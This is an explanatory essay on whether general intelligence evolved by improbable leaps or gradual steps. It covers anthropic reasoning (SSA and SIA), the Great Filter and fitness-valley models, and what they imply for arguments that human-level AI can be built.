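# Did general intelligence evolve by rare leaps or by small steps, and what does the answer imply for building AI?

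## The argument from human evolution to general AI

Humans can learn and solve problems in a very wide range of fields, including ones their ancestors never encountered. Evolution produced this ability without planning it, and many writers on artificial intelligence infer from this that engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. The strength of this inference, called the evolutionary argument, depends on how general intelligence arose. It may have arisen through many ordinary improvements, of a kind that evolution would make on most planets with life, or it may have needed one or more events so improbable that they would happen on almost no planet.

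Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) gave the question its standard form with two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful and easy to discover, so a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains of human ability. Most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so evolution needs extraordinary luck. Only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 succeeds, an illustrative figure rather than an estimate. The observable universe has roughly 10^22 to 10^24 stars, so under Hard Intelligence even a universe trillions of times larger would almost certainly contain no intelligent life. Many less extreme possibilities lie in between, such as one planet in a thousand or one in a billion.

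Anyone who asks how likely evolution is to produce intelligence lives on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are. Observers would therefore find that intelligence evolved on their own planet under either scenario, so Earth's example does not refute the pessimistic one. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places with observers get observed. How much it weakens the evidence depends on which of two competing rules of reasoning is correct, the Self-Sampling Assumption or the Self-Indication Assumption.

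### Natural selection, general intelligence and the timeline

Natural selection requires only that organisms copy themselves, that the copies differ slightly, and that some of the differences affect how many further copies follow. Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, calls it the "almost tautological observation that better replicators end up more common". Selection acts only on the variants that exist at the time, so it cannot preserve a useless half-finished organ for the value the finished organ would have a million generations later. It therefore builds complicated things readily when each intermediate form brings some advantage. When the intermediates are no better than the starting point, or worse, a lineage has to pass through them by chance. Biologists call such a stretch a fitness valley.

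Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps animals leave more offspring. A larger brain uses more energy and slows maturation, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that in a very deadly environment an animal may not live long enough for better learning to make up for these disadvantages.

General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across many different domains, including new ones. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) observe in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the word "intelligence" has no standard meaning in this literature. The breadth of the ability matters most for the evolutionary argument, because its conclusion concerns machines that match people in virtually every domain. An octopus that opens a jar is evidence about problem-solving, but does not by itself show that breadth.

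Earth is about 4.54 billion years old. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, a 2024 genetic dating study, puts the most recent common ancestor of all living things at about 4.2 billion years ago. Eukaryotic cells, the large cells with a nucleus that make up animals, plants and fungi, came much later. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) dates the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes to between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago.

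Researchers disagree about when animals originated. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues favour a date about 800 to 700 million years ago (*Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, 2026), although the oldest undoubted body fossils are only about 574 million years old. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues prefer a date early in the Ediacaran period, which began about 635 million years ago (*Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, 2024). The human and chimpanzee lineages split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, according to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025).

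On these figures, about three fifths of the history of life had passed before the last common ancestor of the eukaryotes lived. The human lineage has been separate for roughly 0.14% of that history.

### Early statements of the argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument when computers could barely recognise a screw on the end of a shaft. His *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) surveyed octopuses, crows, dolphins, elephants and apes, and argued that these "several examples of intelligence" should give engineers great confidence that they could build intelligent machines. He compared intelligence to flight, which animals had shown to be possible long before people achieved it.

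The comparison rests on an argument about search. To find the best arrangement of many components, a designer usually has to examine a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of components. Making useful subassemblies first and then combining them avoids most of this work, because the effort grows only in proportion to the number of stages. For thirty yes-or-no choices, a search through every combination covers about a billion cases (2^30), while three separate stages of ten choices cover about 3,000 (3 × 2^10). Moravec reasoned that evolution has the same search problem as technology, so anything too hard for our technology to design should not appear in nature, and designing the equal of anything that does appear is "not an impossibly difficult task".

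That seems fair for most organs and organisms, but it fails for intelligence, the one trait that observers need in order to be observers. If intelligence were too hard for staged search and arose by freak luck on a single planet, its inhabitants would still find intelligence in nature and could still draw Moravec's conclusion.

Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, went further and wrote that intelligence "develops naturally and does not require improbable leaps". His evidence was again that moderate intelligence had evolved several times. He also based a timetable for AI on the fossil record, in which the first neuron, worms, early vertebrates and humans appeared at intervals of about 300 million years. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920 and computers by 1950, and he expected semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so by analogy truly smart machines should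 follow by 2010. The 2010 prediction was wrong. This counts mainly against converting geological intervals into decades, for which there was never much reason, and only slightly against the claim about leaps.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution could do this, people can produce AI before long, meaning within centuries. His reason for the second is that evolution worked "without requiring any antecedent intelligence or forethought", and people have both.

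Chalmers also lists ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have had help from a superintelligent being, or from processes that no machine can copy. Its history might be too complex to duplicate, or it might have needed an enormous amount of luck. To meet these objections, Chalmers adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so a person who believes in extraordinary luck must now deny that evolution produced intelligence in the required way. This tidies the argument by moving the whole dispute about luck into the first premise, but it also makes that premise a much stronger claim. Everyone in the debate accepts that evolution produced human intelligence, but a believer in Hard Intelligence denies that it did so without extraordinary luck.

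### The premises, one by one

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that earlier writers had run together. One treats evolution as a measure of how difficult the problem of intelligence is, whatever method engineers go on to use. They call it the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. Because it did, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce.
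3. What is non-hard for evolution here is not extremely difficult for engineers, who can therefore build human-level machine intelligence without extreme difficulty.
4. If the task is not extremely difficult, somebody will probably complete it before too long.

Together these premises yield the conclusion that engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

The other argument, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps premises 1 and 2 but replaces the rest with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to run, within a human timescale, as much cumulative selection as the evolution of human intelligence involved. Genetic algorithms, which are programs that repeatedly vary a population of candidate solutions and keep the better ones, should then match some of evolution's results, including human-level intelligence.

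Premise 1 is secure, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant premise 4. The remaining claims are premise 2 (the hardness premise), premise 3 (the engineering premise), and the hardware claim (the computing premise). Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a straightforward simulation of evolution would need far more computing power than foreseeable computers could provide, so the recipe version relies on cleverer search to greatly reduce the computation needed.

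The hardness premise matters to both versions, and the recipe version is doubly weakened if the premise is false. If one planet in a million with early life goes on to produce human-level intelligence, a faithful copy of Earth's evolution would have only a one-in-a-million chance of working, and an engineer would need about a million runs to expect one success.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises:

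| Evidence | Premise | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of human beings | Hardness | Nothing, or a great deal, depending on the rule for reasoning about one's own existence |
| Models and experiments on complex traits | Hardness | Whether selection can assemble a complex function through useful intermediates |
| Dates of the major steps in life's history, and whether they happened once or repeatedly | Hardness | How many improbable events the route to humans could contain |
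| Clever animals outside the human line | Hardness | Whether complex learning and tool use evolve readily from simple nervous systems |
| Brains, fossils, language and culture | Hardness and engineering | Whether the last stretch to humans took a new design or more of an old one |
| Counts of neurons and the price of computing | Computing | How much hardware a copy of evolution would use |
| The record of AI systems | Engineering | How far engineers get by methods of their own |

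No single piece of evidence settles a premise of the argument. Octopuses, crows and elephants, for example, became clever independently, from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. In slides on the same subject, Shulman gives three readings of this fact. First, human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such an ancestor. Second, the improbable part may be the step from the level of a crow or a chimpanzee to that of a human. Third, the ancestor may already have had, by luck, a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. The hardness premise holds only if the first reading is right, and the evidence from these animals alone cannot rule out the other two.

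### Why the engineering premise needs its own support

Even if the hardness premise is true and most planets with life produce intelligence, that only shows what one search process can do with very large resources. Evolution worked on vast numbers of organisms in parallel for hundreds of millions of years after the first neurons, and it tested them in the physical world with no extra resources. Thousands of researchers with a few decades and a limited budget could still fail to find a solution that evolution finds reliably. Shulman and Bostrom therefore insist that confidence in engineers' ability to build intelligence must rest on evidence from outside the evolutionary argument.

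They add that the argument also makes no difference to people who already believe engineers can solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind evolution, since they don't need evolution as evidence. It can change the minds only of people in between, who trust engineers to solve moderately difficult problems and wonder whether intelligence is one of them.

There are decent reasons to hold that moderate view. Engineers can select for intelligence directly, while much of natural selection is driven by other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it gets stuck on designs that a person would notice and abandon. Designers also have options that evolution lacks. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file preserved in the Stanford computer directory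 of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, says that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". But having more options doesn't guarantee that designers will find the right design. The same file is sceptical about Moravec's essay and warns that the AI ideas of the day might fall short of human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power.

Flight is the usual precedent for engineering something that evolution produced. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* presents an imaginary argument from before the first aeroplanes. An optimist forecasts when flight will arrive by estimating when engines will match bird muscle in power for their weight. A sceptic replies that evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to make a bird, and that inventors may have to breed flying machines through similar trial and error.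 Historical data on engines bear out the optimist's forecast. This is evidence that engineers can skip evolution's search, but it is a single case, and people remember it because it succeeded. Flight is also weaker evidence against the hardness premise because insects, birds and bats each evolved it separately, while human-level intelligence is known to have evolved only once and could be a fluke.

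A step may also be very hard for evolution but irrelevant to engineers. As Shulman and Bostrom note, computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry by which cells obtain energy. If the improbable step in Earth's history was a piece of cell chemistry, intelligent life would be very rare, but AI might be no harder to build as a result. The argument from problem difficulty therefore needs the narrower premise that getting from the first nervous systems to intelligence was hard.

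If that part was hard, the argument would fail, but its conclusion could still be true. Researchers can study a working human brain whether or not it arose by luck, and Chalmers gives a separate argument for AI that relies on copying the brain's mechanism and does not depend on how easily brains evolve.

### Gradual paths and probable paths

In Shulman and Bostrom's Non-hard Intelligence scenario, the path to intelligence is smooth and success is likely. In their Hard Intelligence scenario, neither is true. The scenarios are useful as extremes, but pairing these properties makes it easy to infer, wrongly, that if intelligence evolved in small steps, it was bound to evolve. Masley, for instance, argues that an unguided process must have built every part of human thought one small step at a time. Even if this is right, it doesn't establish how many planets would complete the series. Whether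 a path is smooth and how likely it is to be completed are separate questions, and biology has plausible examples of all four combinations.

Eyes are the standard example of a trait that could evolve gradually and was likely to do so. A patch of light-sensitive cells is useful, a patch in a shallow pit is more useful because it reveals the direction of light, and a deeper pit with a lens is better still. Living animals have eyes at each of these stages. Mills and colleagues cite an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved about 40 times, and the biologist Ernst Mayr's view that their evolution is "not at all improbable".

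A change can also be abrupt and still be likely. In its simplest form, multicellular life begins when cells stay attached after dividing instead of separating, which leaves little room for a halfway stage. Yet according to *Experimental snowball earth viscosity drives the evolution of motile multicellularity*, a 2026 study, this change occurred well over 25 times among eukaryotes, and it evolves easily in the laboratory under many kinds of selection. Only a few of the resulting lineages became ecologically dominant, so later steps may be harder even when the first is easy.

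Oxygen-producing photosynthesis may have evolved by an unlikely leap. It couples two light-capturing systems that work separately in other bacteria, and adds a unique catalyst that splits water. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, notes that the process arose only once, in the ancestors of today's cyanobacteria, and that algae and plants acquired it by taking in cells that already had it. Watson calls the view that this was an unlikely innovation "defensible". A single occurrence can't support a much stronger conclusion, and nobody knows how useful the intermediate forms were.

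The remaining combination, a long gradual path that few planets would complete, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a route has 100 small improvements, and at each one a lineage has a 90 percent chance of going the right way and a 10 percent chance of settling permanently into a form that leads nowhere. The chance of completing all 100 is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. With some 22,000 such steps, the odds fall to the 1 in 10^1000 of Hard Intelligence, even though no step is a leap. The odds are this low only if failures are permanent. If lineages can reverse course and try again, or if other lineages can take their place, failures only cause delay, and the path becomes slow but reliable. Watson mentions this possibility as a rival explanation for the late arrival of complex life, in which a large number of innovations each take a while and lead predictably to the next.

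The eukaryotic cell may be an example of slow assembly against poor odds. Kay and colleagues dated duplications in 135 gene families and concluded that the cell's internal skeleton, transport system and nucleus developed between about 3.0 and 2.25 billion years ago, before the cell took in the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, its power supply. By their dating, the whole assembly took around a billion years. *Eukaryogenesis*, a reply published in 2026, objects that this sequence rests on a single type of analysis and that it is too early to discard models in which the merger with the bacterium drove the other changes. If the merger came first and made those changes possible, the origin of eukaryotes would look much more like a leap. That origin may not have been improbable, even though all living eukaryotes descend from one ancestor, since Mills and colleagues argue that an innovation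 can be unique for reasons other than long odds.

Nervous systems might have followed a similar path. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which nervous systems evolve quickly on almost every planet with animals, but few of the possible designs can evolve into a human-level mind. Whichever design arises first fills the available niches and shuts out later ones. Most planets with animals would then never produce human-level intelligence. On the rare planet where the first design could lead to it, the fossil record would still show steady, unremarkable progress from worms to apes. Engineers could meet similar dead ends, though they can switch to a new design more easily than evolution can.

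## What our own existence can tell us

Every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whatever the odds against it were, so this finding reveals little about those odds. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, the new odds between two hypotheses are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability under each hypothesis. If observers are certain to find intelligence in their planet's past under both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

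Our existence does, however, count against a hypothesis on which there would probably be no observers anywhere. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) gives a formula for this. If each of N planets has a chance p of producing observers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 10^24 planets and a p of one in a billion, this is practically 1, so our existence is no evidence against a p that small. With Hard Intelligence's p of 1 in 10^1000, it is about 10^-976. Hard Intelligence is therefore plausible only if the universe is enormously larger than the part we can observe, as some cosmological theories imply.

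Some authors reject the idea that our existence is uninformative. *Abiogenesis* (Whitmire, 2022) makes this argument about the origin of life, but the reasoning would apply equally to intelligence. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it lands heads three times. The probability of that result beforehand was 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed coin, so the chance that this coin is fair drops from 1/2 to 1/9. It would plainly be wrong to say that the result has probability 1 for either coin because we now know it happened, and to conclude that the tosses taught us nothing.

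Whitmire treats a person's own conception in the same way. If a couple has an 85 percent chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1 percent chance with it, and both cases are equally likely at the start, a child of theirs can be 99 percent confident that they used none. This reasoning is sound for a population in which some couples use contraception and others don't, because most children then come from the couples who don't. But the difficulty of evolving life is the same unknown quantity for all Earth-like planets, so the right comparison is between a world where every couple uses contraception and a world where none does. Both worlds have children in them, and the two main rules for such cases disagree about whether a child should favour the world with more children.

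Whitmire also concludes that life is almost certain to arise on an Earth-like planet, but this follows from the starting assumptions. Whitmire gives the "hard" hypothesis a tiny prior probability because life would rarely start if its chemistry were hard. This treats the probability of life if the hypothesis is true as the probability that the hypothesis is true.

### The Self-Sampling and Self-Indication Assumptions

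Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were chosen at random from all actual observers in your reference class, meaning observers of your kind. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist, other things being equal. Below, "SIA" means the two rules used together, as it usually does in this literature.

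Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. Suppose your own room turns out to have a number between 1 and 10. Is heads or tails more likely?

Under SSA, you start with even odds. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 percent of people are if it landed tails. Your room number is therefore 100 times as probable on heads, and learning it raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99 percent. Under SIA, you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number then brings the odds back to even.

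| Rule | Before you learn your room number | After you learn that it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Even odds | 100 to 1 for heads |
| SIA | 100 to 1 for tails | Even odds |

One argument for SIA comes from betting. If God repeated the experiment many times, about 1,000 of every 1,010 people would live in a tails world, while the people in rooms 1 to 10 would divide evenly between heads and tails. People who bet at SIA's odds would break even as a group. A defender of SSA can answer that God tosses the coin only once, so we have no reason to count the people in the other runs, who don't exist.

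In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares SIA's reasoning to a radio show that tosses a coin and rings one number from the directory on heads, or 100 numbers on tails. If your phone rings, tails is clearly the better guess, and SIA treats existing like getting the call. Armstrong argues on the AI Alignment Forum that if the universe contains no exact duplicates of you, SIA is the ordinary update an outsider would make on being told that you exist. However, the outsider could have learned that you don't exist, and you could not. People who find SIA natural think this difference is irrelevant, while those who prefer SSA think it is crucial.

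### Echolocation and intelligence under SSA

Under SSA, we can still learn from Earth's history, except from evidence that observers were bound to find. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation, the ability of bats and some other animals to find their way by sound. Humans could have evolved on a planet without it, so finding it on Earth is informative. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 percent or on 100 percent of the planets with observers like us. Finding it here makes the 100 percent hypothesis 100 times as likely as the other, because a randomly chosen observer would find it with probability 1 instead of 0.01.

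The same calculation gives a ratio of 1 for intelligence and for anything that intelligence requires. Shulman and Bostrom note that the selection effect could hide extreme luck in the origin of life, eukaryotic cells or nervous systems, and even in the layout of the Solar System. It could also hide luck in what echolocation requires. Finding echolocation shows that it evolves readily once a planet has animals with ears and brains, but not how rare such animals are.

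The factor of 100 also holds only if we picked echolocation without knowing whether Earth had it. If we instead choose from the most impressive abilities found in animals, we introduce a selection effect of our own, because every ability we choose is certain to exist. A fair test would also count the useful abilities that never evolved here.

### How SIA favours easy intelligence

Under SIA, our existence is very strong evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. If the universe has the same number of planets with life in both scenarios, there are about 10^1000 times as many civilisations like ours under Non-hard Intelligence as under Hard Intelligence. Someone who began with even odds should therefore conclude that Non-hard Intelligence is about 10^1000 times as likely.

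Ordinary evidence can hardly outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that biologists find evidence making Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as its rival. That would only reduce the factor by which SIA favours the rival from 10^1000 to 10^976, so a believer in SIA would still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard. SIA also counts against less extreme difficulty. If one hypothesis says intelligence evolves on one planet in ten and another says one in a billion, SIA favours the first by a factor of 100 million. Shulman calls this almost an a priori argument, because the result hardly depends on any facts about evolution.

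The full factor applies only if civilisations with our particular evidence become more common in step with civilisations in general, and they may not. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved within the first billion years, there would be more civilisations but fewer with a history like ours. Taken together with SIA, our late arrival seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence usually takes several billion years and evolves on a good share of planets with life. (The physicist Brandon Carter used the same lateness, without SIA, to argue that intelligence is rare.)

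We also see no aliens. If civilisations were common and spread between the stars, one of them might have colonised Earth before humans evolved, or at least be visible. Some barrier, known as the Great Filter, must prevent this. It could come before intelligence, so that few planets produce any, or after it, if interstellar travel is impractical or civilisations destroy themselves first. SIA favours a later barrier, because that allows many more observers in our position. Suppose you give the later barrier a probability of 0.1 percent, and the alternative is an earlier barrier that makes intelligence a billion times rarer. SIA turns odds of 999 to 1 against the later barrier into odds of about a million to 1 in favour.

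A late filter is partly bad news for the prospects of AI. Shulman and Bostrom cite Katja Grace's argument that very capable AI would help a civilisation overcome the obstacles to interstellar travel. If the sky is empty although civilisations are common, perhaps none of them ever builds such AI. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) instead argues that SIA and the silent sky together support the existence of "destructive infections" on a cosmic scale. Both arguments try to explain why we see no other civilisations if, as SIA suggests, they are common.

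The simulation argument changes the count of observers again. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, advanced civilisations might run so many that simulated people with our experiences far outnumber biological ones. Under SIA, even a small initial probability that we are simulated can then become near certainty. In that case, the number of observers like us depends mainly on how much of the universe's computing material civilisations claim. Once there are enough civilisations to claim most of it, there would be few additional observers if intelligence were even easier to evolve. SIA is therefore compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though not with Hard Intelligence in any universe of moderate size. SIA also directly favours AI being feasible, since AI would make large simulated populations easier to create.

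Infinite universes are the most serious problem for the argument. If you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises that probability to 1. But an infinite universe contains infinitely many civilisations even if only one planet in 10^1000 produces one, so a simple count no longer favours Non-hard Intelligence. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* asks whether such infinities can be compared in a principled way. Counting observers per unit of volume would restore the factor of 10^1000, but this requires an assumption beyond SIA.

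### Objections to each rule

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. Neal (2006) gives a version with numbers in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Two cosmological theories fit the evidence equally well, but the first predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the second only ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA considers the first theory a trillion times as likely. If experiments then seem to refute it, the philosopher concludes that the experimenters made a mistake, because mistakes are much more common than one in a trillion.

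Neal separates two cases that this story conflates. The theories may disagree about the size of the universe, or about how densely observers occur in a universe of a given size. Neal finds no clear verdict when they disagree about size, but defends the philosopher's reasoning when they disagree about density. Hard and Non-hard Intelligence disagree about density, so the objection is weaker here than in cosmology. Even so, this seems like a strong conclusion about biology to reach without studying any organisms.

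SSA has a strange consequence of its own, the Doomsday Argument. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that you are roughly the 60 billionth. A randomly chosen human is 1,000 times as likely to have that position if the total is 200 billion, so SSA multiplies the odds of early extinction by 1,000. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* cancels this shift with SIA, which first weights each possible future by the number of people in it. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds the arguments for this weighting inadequate and concludes that avoiding the Doomsday Argument requires a different solution.

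The more basic problem for SSA is the choice of reference class. In the coin toss, if your class contains only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, everyone in it is in your situation whether the coin lands heads or tails, and the answer changes from 100/101 to 1/2. Neal objects that this choice doesn't reflect any belief about the world, so it shouldn't change what we believe about it.

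The choice of reference class matters just as much for evolution. If the class is "beings who can ask how they evolved", our existence does not distinguish Hard from Non-hard Intelligence. If the class is "all animals", it does. Planets where intelligence never evolved may still have plenty of animals, so under Hard Intelligence the share of animals with human-level minds is smaller by a factor of roughly 10^1000. Finding yourself human would then favour Non-hard Intelligence about as strongly as SIA does. Brewer and colleagues, who defend a rule close to SSA, argue that any sufficiently large class gives the same substantive conclusions. That holds for their example of a woman using her Welsh birth to estimate the relative populations of countries, but here the two classes still lead to different conclusions. The narrower class is usually defended on the grounds that a worm could never wonder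 which animal it is. This seems fair, though it leaves unclear whether chimpanzees and Neanderthals belong in the class.

Neal shows that SIA avoids the problem. Suppose a hypothesis implies C observers in the reference class, of whom D have exactly your evidence. SIA multiplies the hypothesis's probability by C, and SSA multiplies it by the fraction of the class with your evidence, D/C. Together they multiply it by D, which doesn't depend on the class you chose.

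### Using all the evidence instead

Neal proposes dropping both rules and conditioning on everything you know, including all your memories, but only in the form "someone with these memories exists". Any one observer has a tiny chance, ε, of having exactly your memories. Among M observers, the chance that somebody has them is about Mε, so a hypothesis with twice as many observers makes your evidence twice as probable. Neal's method therefore usually gives the same results as SIA, without a reference class or a special principle about existence.

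Brewer and colleagues consider those results presumptuous. They calculate that a woman who knew only her own memories, and who started out open to frequencies of life spanning many orders of magnitude, would become 99.9 percent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. They add a second condition, that she is the observer whose evidence we are considering. With M observers, this has probability 1/M. Multiplying Mε by 1/M leaves ε, however many observers there are, provided there is at least one. Her existence then rules out only hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers, which is the same result SSA gives. The two sides disagree about whether to include the second condition, and calling the method "using all the evidence" does not settle that.

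Some physicists object to anything like the second condition. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, point out that we have no evidence that a random process selected us, and conclude that we should not calculate as though one had. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) replies that ordinary science depends on treating ourselves as typical. In a large enough universe, some laboratory will get any given result by accident, whichever theory is true, so if our evidence is only that some laboratory got the result, no experiment can reject a theory. *Typicality Defended* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by requiring that the probabilities a theory gives to all possible observations add up to 1.

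Conditioning on detailed memories, as Neal proposes, avoids this difficulty if the universe is large but has no exact duplicates of anyone. In an infinite universe, somebody probably has your memories under either scenario, so that person's existence no longer favours easy intelligence. *Prediction and typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) argues more generally that when a theory contains many copies of us, conditioning on everything we know is not enough, and we also need an assumption about which copy we are likely to be.

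### What remains for biology

If someone accepts SIA or Neal's method, and a universe in which the counts make sense, biological evidence can add little on whether the hardness premise is true. It can still help to show how long intelligence usually takes to evolve, and whether it evolves on most planets with life or on a small fraction of them. But a biologist who accepted these assumptions and found a step in human ancestry that looked improbable would have to conclude that the step was easier than it looked, or that other routes to intelligence avoid it.

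Under SSA with a class of intelligent observers, or under the rule of Brewer and colleagues, the question is almost entirely biological. The evidence has to come from facts that our existence did not guarantee, such as when the major steps happened, whether they also happened outside the human line, and how the traits work and could have been assembled. This evidence is much weaker than SIA's factor of 10^1000, so starting opinions matter. Evidence that favours easy intelligence by 100 to 1 raises a person's confidence in it from 50 percent to 99 percent, but from one in a thousand to only about 9 percent.

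The dispute between the rules is unresolved, but much biological work can proceed without resolving it. If an experiment shows that selection can build a complex trait through useful intermediates, that is evidence for easy evolution under both SSA and SIA.

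## How complex traits evolve in models and experiments

Evolution experiments avoid the selection effect that biases the evidence from Earth's history, because researchers can start many populations from the same ancestor, let them evolve, and count the failures along with the successes. No such experiment has produced anything like general intelligence, but several have produced traits that depend on many parts working together. Researchers also use mathematical models to estimate how long such traits should take to evolve.

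### Fitness landscapes and valleys

Biologists often picture evolution as movement across a landscape. Each point is a possible genotype, neighbouring points differ by one mutation, and the height of a point is its fitness, the number of offspring an organism with that genotype can expect to leave. Selection pushes a population uphill. A fitness valley is a dip on the way to a higher peak, and a plateau is a level stretch.

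Populations can cross both. Weissman, Desai and colleagues calculated how long this takes in organisms that reproduce without sex (*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, 2009). Suppose a population has N = 1 million members, and a particular mutation occurs with probability μ = 1 in 100 million per birth and raises fitness by s = 1 percent. New mutants appear at a rate of Nμ, or one every 100 generations. Most die out by chance while they are still rare, and only a fraction of about s spreads. Mutants that go on to spread therefore appear at a rate of Nμs, or about one every 10,000 generations.

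Now suppose that the same benefit needs two mutations, and that the first has no effect by itself. If both had to occur in the same individual at once, the rate would be Nμ²s, or one success per trillion generations. But the first mutant's descendants can survive for a long time by chance, and any of them can acquire the second mutation. Such a family has a probability of about 1/T of lasting T generations. If it does, it typically grows to about T members, which gives the second mutation roughly T × T opportunities to occur. Each opportunity has a probability μs of producing a double mutant that spreads, so a family is likely to succeed if it lasts about 1/√(μs) generations, which is 100,000 here. Only about one family in 100,000 lasts that long. Since Nμ new families start in each generation, the overall rate is about Nμ√(μs), or one success per 10 million generations.

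This formula requires N to be well above 1/√(μs), so that a family can grow large enough without taking over the whole population, and Nμ to be well below 1, so that successful families don't overlap. The example meets both conditions. The result agrees with one Iwasa and colleagues derived in 2004 and with simulations by Weissman and colleagues. In smaller populations, the first mutation usually spreads to everyone by chance before the second arises. If the first mutation is clearly harmful and reduces fitness by δ, its carriers remain few and each new family's chance of success falls to about μs/δ.

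With the same μ and s, the formulas for the different cases give these approximate waits, in generations:

| Population size | One helpful mutation | Two mutations, the first neutral | Two mutations, the first costing 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1 million | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 billion |
| 1 billion | 10 | 40,000 | 10 million |

Ten million generations is about 27,000 years for a microbe that divides once a day, but 200 million years for an animal with a 20-year generation time. A single plateau is therefore a minor obstacle for microbes. Several harmful intermediates in a row are much worse, because each additional one that lowers fitness by 1 percent makes the crossing a million times slower. A billion microbes that needed three mutations, with both intermediates harmful, would wait about 10 trillion generations. At one division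 a day, that is 27 billion years, or six times the age of the Earth. An additional neutral intermediate slows the crossing only about 30 times if the population is large enough.

These waits are for one particular mutation or pair. If any of a thousand separate pairs would provide the benefit, the wait would be a thousand times shorter. Populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take an immediately helpful mutation that leads to a dead end, according to *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* shows that chance differences between genetically identical individuals can speed up a crossing.

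Mathematical models can be used to calculate how long a complex trait takes to evolve, but only from facts about the intermediates that must be found some other way. Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that very little is known about which fitness landscapes are typical in nature.

A complex trait may be easier to evolve than it looks, partly because evolution reuses old parts for new functions, which biologists call exaptation. The trait's parts may already have been useful for something else, so that only the last change, which brought them together, was new.

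### Traits built from useful intermediates

The best-known calculation of a gradual path is Nilsson and Pelger's 1994 model of the eye. It starts with a flat patch of tissue that has a protective layer on top, light receptors in the middle and dark pigment below. As *The Evolution of Complex Organs* explains, a length, a width or the density of a protein changes by 0.005 percent in each generation, and the model keeps changes that improve the calculated image. The patch turns into a camera-type eye in about 364,000 generations, which is less than half a million years for an animal that breeds once a year. Over that time, the changes compound to a factor of about 80 million, spread over many different measurements.

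This model combines a calculation of how far the eye's shape has to change with a cautious guess at the speed of change. People sometimes call it a simulation, though it includes no mutation or competition. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* varies the assumptions, and its preliminary analyses support the original estimate. It also notes that the model covers only the eye's geometry. The model takes for granted the receptor cells and any nervous system that could use a sharper image. Within those limits, the argument is strong because, by the laws of optics, each small change in shape improves the image.

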